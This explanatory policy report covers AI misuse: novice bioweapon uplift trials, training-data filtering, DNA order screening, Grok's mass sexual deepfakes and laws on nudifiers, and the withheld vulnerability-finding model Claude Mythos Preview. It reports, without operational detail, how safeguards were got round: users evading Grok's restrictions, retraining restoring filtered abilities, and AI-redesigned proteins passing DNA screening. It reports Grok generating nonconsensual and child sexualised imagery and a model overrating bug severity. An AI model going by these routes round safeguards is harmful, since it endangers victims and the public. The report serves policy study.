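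Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that figure carried over to real attacks, which is a big assumption, taking the model away would remove about 29% of the expected harm, or 62% at the top of the range.

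The participants were not very impressed with the models. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People with AI came to see it as less helpful as the weeks went by, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The result offers only limited reassurance. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps together, as they would in a real project, so a real attacker's absolute chances could be lower than theirs. A trial with 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work is hard to repeat for each new model.

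The models also gave worse advice than the first analysis suggested. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting an important part of the planning right, but only 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which makes the practical work look like less of an obstacle. However, they may also have been the most careful participants, so the others might not have done as well with a correct plan. The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a new trial might well find more uplift.

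Biologists often say that *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes only from practice, protects the public from amateurs. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that security experts rely too much on this idea. Hong and colleagues' own data give their argument some support. Keeping cells alive was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, but 55% of the people without AI managed it.

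*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training could benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can spot a bad answer, so novices may also be the wrong people to study. The review also cites newer work in which frontier models gave accurate guidance on producing a live human virus. Together, the trials suggest that mid-2025 models help modestly in the laboratory and that current models probably help more, but there is no good measurement of how much more.

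A large laboratory effect need not mean an equally large rise in attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, presumably because other obstacles would remain.

The choice of comparison is starting to matter as much as the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developer of the new model Beam, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either Beam or Kimi K3. The trial included no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant. A company deciding whether its own release adds danger can reasonably compare its model with one that people can already download. But if every developer compares its model only with the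 last one released, each increase in uplift can look small while the total uplift over a search engine keeps growing.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

Filtering the training data could spare a developer from guessing who is asking. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted long retraining, also measured how much computation the filtering took and how much data it removed. In one version, a list of terms flagged suspect documents, and a small classifier selected which of them to drop. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the final phase of training, this two-stage filter removed about 5% of documents, while the list alone removed about 9%.

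The filtered models did as well as the others outside biology, but it is less clear how much the filtering hinders biologists. The list includes "pathogen", which also appears in papers on vaccines and crop disease, and the team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. A vaccine researcher would probably notice gaps that a general test would not reveal.

Measuring dangerous knowledge is also difficult. The team used a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless topics related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that hid the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. This is good evidence that those models lacked the facts, but they were small, and a larger model might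 work out some of what the filter removed.

Teaching the models falsehoods worked less well. The researchers took a collection of texts on the dangerous topics, had a language model rewrite them with deliberate errors, and added the altered texts to the training data. The filtered models often scored higher on those topics afterwards. The team suspects that even the erroneous texts taught the models enough biology vocabulary to guess better.

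Filtered models can still use dangerous text that somebody gives them, which could even be an advantage with a hosted model. A company could keep a separate library of sensitive research and let the model consult it only for approved virologists, so that the filter hinders their work less. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model, so the uplift may be limited, though a beginner may need the model to explain it.

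The developers of Evo 2 tried something similar with DNA instead of words. They trained this open model on about 9 trillion units of DNA sequence from all the main branches of life, but left out viruses that can infect human cells. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as intended. It also makes the model less useful to researchers who study those viruses for medical purposes.

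The exclusion doesn't seem to work well against people who can retrain the model. In 2025, James Black and colleagues reported that further training on viral sequences restored part of the missing ability. O'Brien and colleagues' filter held up better in their tests, but the two results are hard to compare because O'Brien's model works with text and Black's with genomes.

The protection gained by excluding dangerous viruses from training data also depends on how inventive these models are. A team led by Samuel King used a genome model to design viruses that infect bacteria (published in *Science*, 2026). In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026) disputes some coverage that described the viruses as new. The post compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of one poem, and then asking for a poem that starts with that poem's opening lines.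 If such models mostly rework what they have seen, excluding dangerous viruses should help a good deal, at least until someone adds them back to the training data. The author still wants this kind of research to stop.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists buy custom-made DNA from companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In the chain from development to impact, this screening happens between use and initial harm. It is a social measure, and it works the same way whether the customer had help from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

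Screening DNA orders should be well targeted. The supplier can see the customer's name, address and the sequence ordered, while a model's developer sees only a question. Most researchers will never have an order flagged, and those who do can usually explain it and receive the DNA a little later. The same reasoning supports controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons.

Screening of DNA orders is widespread but incomplete. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen, has long estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Other companies may screen less thoroughly or not at all. Some laboratories now own benchtop machines that make DNA, and no outside company sees what these machines produce unless the manufacturer builds in a check.

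Test results have been mixed. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at MIT sent 38 companies orders that should have raised an alarm, and 36 filled them. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past several screening programs. After their makers improved them, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows whether the proteins would have been dangerous. The fix took months and reached existing customers as a software update, which is much easier than recalling an open-weight model.

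Attackers will improve as well. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median expert on tasks that involve evading such screening. Governments are therefore also paying for defences that don't depend on stopping the order. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

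The law requires less screening than the arguments for it justify. The US government has published voluntary guidance for DNA companies since 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump ordered officials in May 2025 to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. No federal law required screening when senators introduced a bill in early 2026 to make it compulsory. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act.

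Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage. They pay for the checks and follow-up calls, while an impatient customer or an attacker can take the order to a competitor that does neither. A legal duty to screen would remove this problem within one country, but DNA is easy to post, so a national law would also need to cover imports.

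## Sexual deepfakes: banning a tool, a use or an ability

Biology tools are hard to restrict because scientists mostly use them for good, but a *nudification* tool, or nudifier, has almost no good use. It turns a photo of a clothed person into a realistic picture of the same person naked. Euronews (2026) reports that this now takes seconds and a single photo from social media. The results are *sexual deepfakes*, realistic sexual images or videos of real people who never posed for them.

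Governments can punish people who make or share sexual deepfakes, which is a social measure, or ban the tools built to make them, which limits capabilities at the diffusion step. General image models can also make sexual deepfakes, because they draw almost anything a user describes and alter photos on request. Governments can press the developers of these models to remove that ability or to train the models to refuse.

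### Grok on X

The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from a general-purpose model, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI and built into his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature that let users ask Grok to alter pictures on the site. According to LexisNexis, typical requests were "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes". Grok often posted the result as a public reply, where the woman in the photo and her followers could see it.

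The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made on X up to 8 January. With the help of AI software, it classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, or about 23,000 when scaled up.

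The sample of 20,000 is large enough to put the true figure for children between about 19,000 and 28,000, allowing for sampling error. The definition of "sexualised" matters more, because CCDH included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. It also did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images must show people who asked for them, or people who don't exist.

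The New York Times (2026) more cautiously estimated that at least 41% of Grok's image posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. It still found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexual deepfakes on other websites.

X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. The next day, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible. The restriction covered only X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*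 (2026) reports that WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website in June, and that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million.

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a few weeks in January. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January but decided on 3 February that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the company that made the model (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). It could therefore pursue only X, over what appeared on the site. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It has made no findings against X over Grok, though it could eventually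 fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

The European Commission has been investigating X since January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster, concluding in June that the deepfakes had broken privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

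X's announcement of 14 January came before any of these decisions, so public anger and the threat of being blocked probably influenced X more than the law did. The announcement also suggests that X could have launched the feature with a restriction on undressing real people, which did not require removing Grok's ability to draw people.

### Laws on sharing, making and supplying

Three sets of laws now apply, at different steps between building a model and the harm.

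| Law | What it does | Step it tries to prevent | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Punishes people who publish the images | Use | In force since May 2025 |
| | Makes platforms remove them within 48 hours | Impact | In force since May 2026 |
| British criminal offences | Punish people who share or create the images | Use | In force |
| British ban on nudification tools | Punishes people who make or supply the tools | Diffusion | Passed in 2026 |
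| EU ban under the AI Act | Keeps nudifiers and poorly safeguarded general systems off the market | Diffusion and use | In force since 2 December 2026 |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made by AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. An Ohio man pleaded guilty in 2026 in what was apparently the first conviction. The Act doesn't punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it, and it doesn't restrict the tools used to make deepfakes. Free-speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that platforms, which have 48 hours to remove reported images, will delete lawful ones too, because the Act gives the person who posted them no procedure for contesting a removal.

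Britain goes further. Sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a specific offence in England and Wales since January 2024, and creating one, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since February 2026. In December 2025, the government announced that it would also ban nudification tools, and it used the Crime and Policing Bill to do so. Platforms have new duties too, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

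The EU's ban is the most interesting of the three for deciding whether to ban a tool, a use or an ability, because it treats single-purpose and general systems differently. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban applies only when they put one of two kinds of system on the market or into service. The first is a system intended to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The second is a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

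The ban covers child sexual abuse material even when the images are wholly synthetic. The rule on intimate images made without consent covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexual activity. This leaves room for medical images, clothing try-on apps, nude art, and tools that reliably collect the consent of the person shown. The rule would not cover many of the bikini pictures Grok made of adults.

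The ban also prohibits *deployers* from using AI to make either kind of material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. If a boy at home uses AI to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude, that is mainly a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires every member state, by June 2027, to make it a crime to publish such images if they are likely to cause serious harm.

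### The first days of the EU ban

Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The ten sites had about 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the one site that seemed to be gone was governed by Estonian law.

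Mantzarlis and his co-author Benjamin Shultz tested the ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites would probably have accepted a real victim's photo too, since they seemed to rely mostly on asking users to tick a box saying they had consent. A site could still claim otherwise, because the test picture depicted nobody real and undressing it broke no rule about consent.

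The EU ban is only a few days old, so it is too early to call it a failure. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and on the first day the Commission sent requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). But governments were poorly prepared. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until January. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*), but Austria had not even named a responsible authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

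Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed a new ban when it had hardly enforced its existing rules. Her doubt is fair for Grok, which is part of a very large platform, but not for the nudifier sites, because the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines and doesn't cover standalone apps (Tech Policy Press, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*).

Earlier cases suggest that persistent authorities can close such sites. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifier sites in 2024, and a year later about ten of the sites were offline or closed to Californians. Pressure on suppliers can work faster. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025 after a company it depended on stopped serving it. Mantzarlis found that the remaining nudifiers still rely on ordinary companies such as Cloudflare and Google.

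### Taking nudity or children out of the training data

Image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, so a developer can try to leave out the dangerous ones, starting with child sexual abuse material. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B, a public list of about five billion image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image model. He found 3,226 links to suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand. The list's makers withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

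Removing those images is right regardless, since each one records a crime against a child. But Thiel thought they might not have added much to what the models could produce, because a model can combine things it has learned separately. Early image models could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, though they had seen few such pictures, if any, because they had learned what armchairs and avocados look like. Similarly, a model that has seen ordinary pictures of children and legal pornography of adults may be able to produce abuse images unlike any it has seen. Neither ability is harmful alone, but to prevent the combination, the developer has to remove one of them almost completely.

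In 2022, Stability AI tried to remove the ability to make pornography from its image model, Stable Diffusion. It trained version 2.0 on data from which a strict filter had removed sexual images. Users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, so the company loosened it within weeks. Many users stayed with version 1.5, which they had already downloaded.

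In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models*, Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative of removing images of children from the training data. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. No detection method they tried found every child in a data set. When even a small share of the images of children remained, users of the filtered model needed only a few more attempts to get the picture. Further training could restore the ability even after perfect filtering. The filtered models also became worse at drawing other things connected with children. The researchers concluded that current filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones.

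This is a much worse result than O'Brien and colleagues got with biology, where filtering held up against long retraining. The difference makes sense because knowledge of biological weapons consists of many facts that are hard to work out from other facts, while a child with glasses is a simple combination of familiar things.

Removing a concept after training doesn't seem more reliable. Minh Pham and colleagues (2023) examined seven methods for erasing concepts from image models and were able to recover the supposedly erased concepts after using each one.

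Developers have even fewer options for preventing sexual deepfakes of adults. The user supplies the victim's face in a photo, so the developer can only remove the model's ability to generate nudity, and a determined user of an open-weight model can restore it.

### Open models and their add-ons

People have done this on a large scale. An *add-on* is a small file that adjusts a downloaded image model so that it draws a particular person, style or act well. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2025), found almost 35,000 downloadable models and add-ons for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, and 96% of the files depicted women. The download count doesn't show how many sexual images people made, and some fans may just want harmless pictures of a film star, but many of the files were openly meant for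 sexual pictures.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, found 20,254 AI-made images posted to one dark web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 and judged more than 2,500 to be illegal. The makers mostly used open-weight models on their own computers. In 2025 the charity found 3,440 AI-made videos of child abuse, compared with 13 the year before.

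In May 2025, Civitai, the main website for sharing add-ons for AI image generators, banned those that depict real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users then moved thousands of them to another host, but the files became harder to find for casual visitors, who make up much of the demand.

Open-weight models also make it harder to separate single-purpose tools from general ones. At least two of the nudifier sites that Mantzarlis tested sent users' photos to a model that the sites labelled as Qwen, a general open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A nudifier can be little more than a web page, a payment form and somebody else's model. If an authority closes the page, the model is still available and the owner can build another page.

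AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German civil-rights organisation, argued that developers of open models who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their work. The EU largely accepted this. According to Köver, anyone who removes the safeguards from an open model counts as the provider of a new system and is liable for it. This seems fair to the original developer, but it moves liability from a company that regulators can find to people who are often anonymous.

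### What each restriction would cost

The misuse-use tradeoff strongly favours banning nudifiers. A couple might agree to use one, and the EU leaves room for a tool that verifies consent, but nudifiers have few other legitimate uses. A ban without exceptions would be worthwhile even if it only halved abuse.

A general image model has many good uses, including advertising, films, medical teaching and removing strangers from the background of family photos. Making it unable to draw naked bodies would damage some of these uses, and the Stable Diffusion episode suggests that it would also make ordinary pictures of people worse. Refusing to undress people in uploaded photos would do far less damage, because few honest users ask for it. Köver notes that people can also get around OpenAI's and Google's refusals. But refusals would have stopped most of what happened on X, where users typed a few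 plain words and got a picture.

This is why hosted models should have strict safeguards before launch, regardless of what is done about open models. xAI controlled every copy of Grok that X's users could access. According to Vergnolle, xAI's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

Laws that punish users apply whatever tool they choose, including a model on a private computer. They also put the blame on the user, where supporters of the neutrality thesis think it belongs. But the police have to identify each user first, and the authorities can't prosecute anything like a million people for one week's images.

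### Misogyny and ease

Some feminists and digital-rights groups say that the root of the problem is contempt for women, and they have good evidence. In an American survey published in 2017, before the word "deepfake" was in use, about one in eight adult social media users said that somebody had shared a sexual image of them without consent or threatened to. It is also hard to call DeepNude, an early nudifier that appeared in 2019, a neutral tool, because it worked properly only on pictures of women and gave men female bodies.

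Women in public life remain the main targets. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including 46 women. Their headline figure, one in six women members, includes people whose names appeared only in old search results or on pages advertising a nudifier. They found manipulated images online of eight members, all women, or about 3% of the women members. But the pages that put a nudifier next to a politician's portrait encourage visitors to make more.

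If misogyny is the cause, the remedies are better education, police who take complaints seriously and support for victims. These would also help when a former partner shares real photos, which no restriction on AI can prevent. There is little research on how much such programmes reduce deepfakes, and changing what boys think of girls takes years.

The reply is that easier tools led to more abuse. People could already fake nude photos with editing software, but it took skill and an evening's work, and most never bothered. The attitudes of men on X presumably did not worsen between 28 and 30 December, but by 30 December they had a free tool in an app they already used, and they made more than a million images with it.

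Ease of access probably matters most for teenagers, because a 14-year-old who finds nothing in the app store will often give up. In a survey of 1,200 young Americans that the child-safety organisation Thorn published in 2025, 2% admitted to making a deepfake nude of someone else, and they described finding the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. That is only about two dozen people, so the details are uncertain. The men on the dark web forum already have their own copies of the tools, so only the police can stop them.

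## Claude Mythos Preview: withholding a model that finds software flaws

A tool that finds software flaws has many legitimate uses, whereas a nudifier has almost none. But legitimate and criminal users of the tool search for flaws in the same way, and differ only in what they do with the flaws they find.

Almost every large program contains mistakes. A *vulnerability* is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the program's makers never meant to allow, such as crashing a machine or reading its files. An *exploit* is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Developers fix a vulnerability by releasing a *patch*, a corrected piece of code. A patch protects only the people who install it.

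On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access for defensive work to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Withholding the model was a capability limit meant to allow time for a social measure, fixing as much of the world's software as possible.

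### What the model could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report the test results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In one test, they gave the model vulnerabilities that Mozilla had already patched in the part of its Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned these vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The exploits worked in a stripped-down test program, which is easier to attack than a complete browser.

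The team also looked for unknown flaws in real software. They put each program in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a short paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability, and let it read the code and experiment. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

One of the flaws had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When a computer receives data over the internet, it reports to the sender which stretches have arrived, so that the sender can resend only the gaps. OpenBSD kept a list of these gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch made sense, but not the start. An attacker could report a start so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, causing OpenBSD to treat the same number as both before the gap and after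 everything received so far. OpenBSD would then delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to the deleted entry, and crash.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced this flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Users don't need to be experts either. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

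Anthropic tested its own product, and a frightening model is good publicity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. He may be right about finding them, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. Outside testers did see a jump in that skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

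Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the model to attack software. Its skill at this came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made it better at writing patches. Filtering the dangerous subject out of the training data worked on small models in biology, but it is unlikely to work well here. A model has to understand how code goes wrong to repair bugs, so removing that knowledge would also make it a poor programmer.

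Anthropic could still control who used the model and what it would do for them. In April, Anthropic said it would develop safeguards to block dangerous outputs and try them first on a less capable model. By 6 October, it had a three-level access programme through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models, including the later Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

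In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners' search had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had helped to find, compared with 22 found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. The new model doesn't explain the whole increase, because the team had also become much better at directing models and filtering their output, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

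Mozilla and Cloudflare have paid staff who can fix their code. Much of the world's software also depends on open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

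| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share that developers had patched doubled. Over those five months, developers patched about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Outside firms have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models have produced, so the queue for review is longer than the backlog.

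These figures probably overstate the problem. Anthropic misses some patches that developers release without an announcement. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of those flaws may not be real. But there is a shortage of people to fix the flaws. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records in September for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, and reported the results in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it had 202. He also found that Claude had overrated the severity of the flaws. Among those rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers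 gave 51.3% those ratings.

Anthropic's figures had shown a similar decline. In April, its reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By May, they had confirmed only 62% of the 1,752 open-source flaws they checked that the model had rated high or critical. The model has clearly found thousands of real flaws, but the count of "more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities" is probably too high, at least if partners relied on the model's own ratings.

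The backlog matters because a head start helps only to the extent that maintainers use it to fix flaws. Suppose a program has 100 vulnerabilities and a model can find 60 of them. If the maintainers get the model first and fix all 60, an attacker who gets it a year later will have few flaws left to find with it. If they fix only 12% of the 60, the attacker will find about 53 that still work.

### Adaptation buffers

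In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this kind of head start an *adaptation buffer*. It is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner was arguing against *nonproliferation*, the strategy of keeping a dangerous capability in few hands. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed to do this indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner objected that, although the best model of the day gets more expensive to build every year, any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper once somebody has reached it. A government can therefore monitor the most advanced models by watching a few large computing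 centres, but it can't keep older capabilities contained that way for long. She compared this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until the authorities had to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She thinks nobody can withhold a skill like hacking a power grid for long, because it is a fixed level of ability. She still supports short delays, and thinks society can lengthen the buffer by holding a model back or by forecasting its abilities earlier. She cares most about how people use that time. She suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building new defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a large attack.

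For Mythos Preview, the buffer began on 7 April 2026 at the latest. When it ends depends largely on how far open-weight models trail the frontier in computer security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months this summer, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on 16 October.

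| Estimate of the lag | Length | When an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would be due |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | October to November 2026 |

By the two recent estimates, the buffer has already run out. It may be longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually big advance, and AISI warns that its figure does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, the best open-weight model in October. If the lag is counted back from its August launch, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, likewise matched the previous version, GLM-5.2, to Opus 4.6 from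 February. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Chinese models have stayed behind American ones in CAISI's security tests since early 2025.

The buffer could also end early. Toner worries that somebody will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and Mozilla's experience suggests technique matters a lot. Somebody could steal the weights. And Anthropic controlled only its own model, and AISI saw a similar jump that April in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

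Defenders keep one advantage after a buffer ends, since by then they should have a better model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a February estimate by AISI that the length of security tasks models can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. Length here means the time an expert would need to do the task. At this rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long. Toner thinks better models can help defend against older ones to some extent, but only where somebody has deployed them.

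### The case for resilience

On 6 May, the American journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is a normal technology. He admires Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that it is, and accepts that AI's effects on jobs so far fit their account. He is much less comfortable about the risks. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they did not "transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

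Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to them, Thompson thinks that AI is different because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including rules that stop companies from selling some models.

They answer that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. To make a nuclear bomb a country needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but nothing comparable stands in the way of a capable model. The methods are widely known and rivals catch up within months. If a government relies on withholding, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could break its main defence, and the damage would be worse if it had built no others. To hold the line it would have to restrict open-weight models, then access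 to hosted ones, and finally license releases. (Weeks later, in June, a government order took two models offline.)

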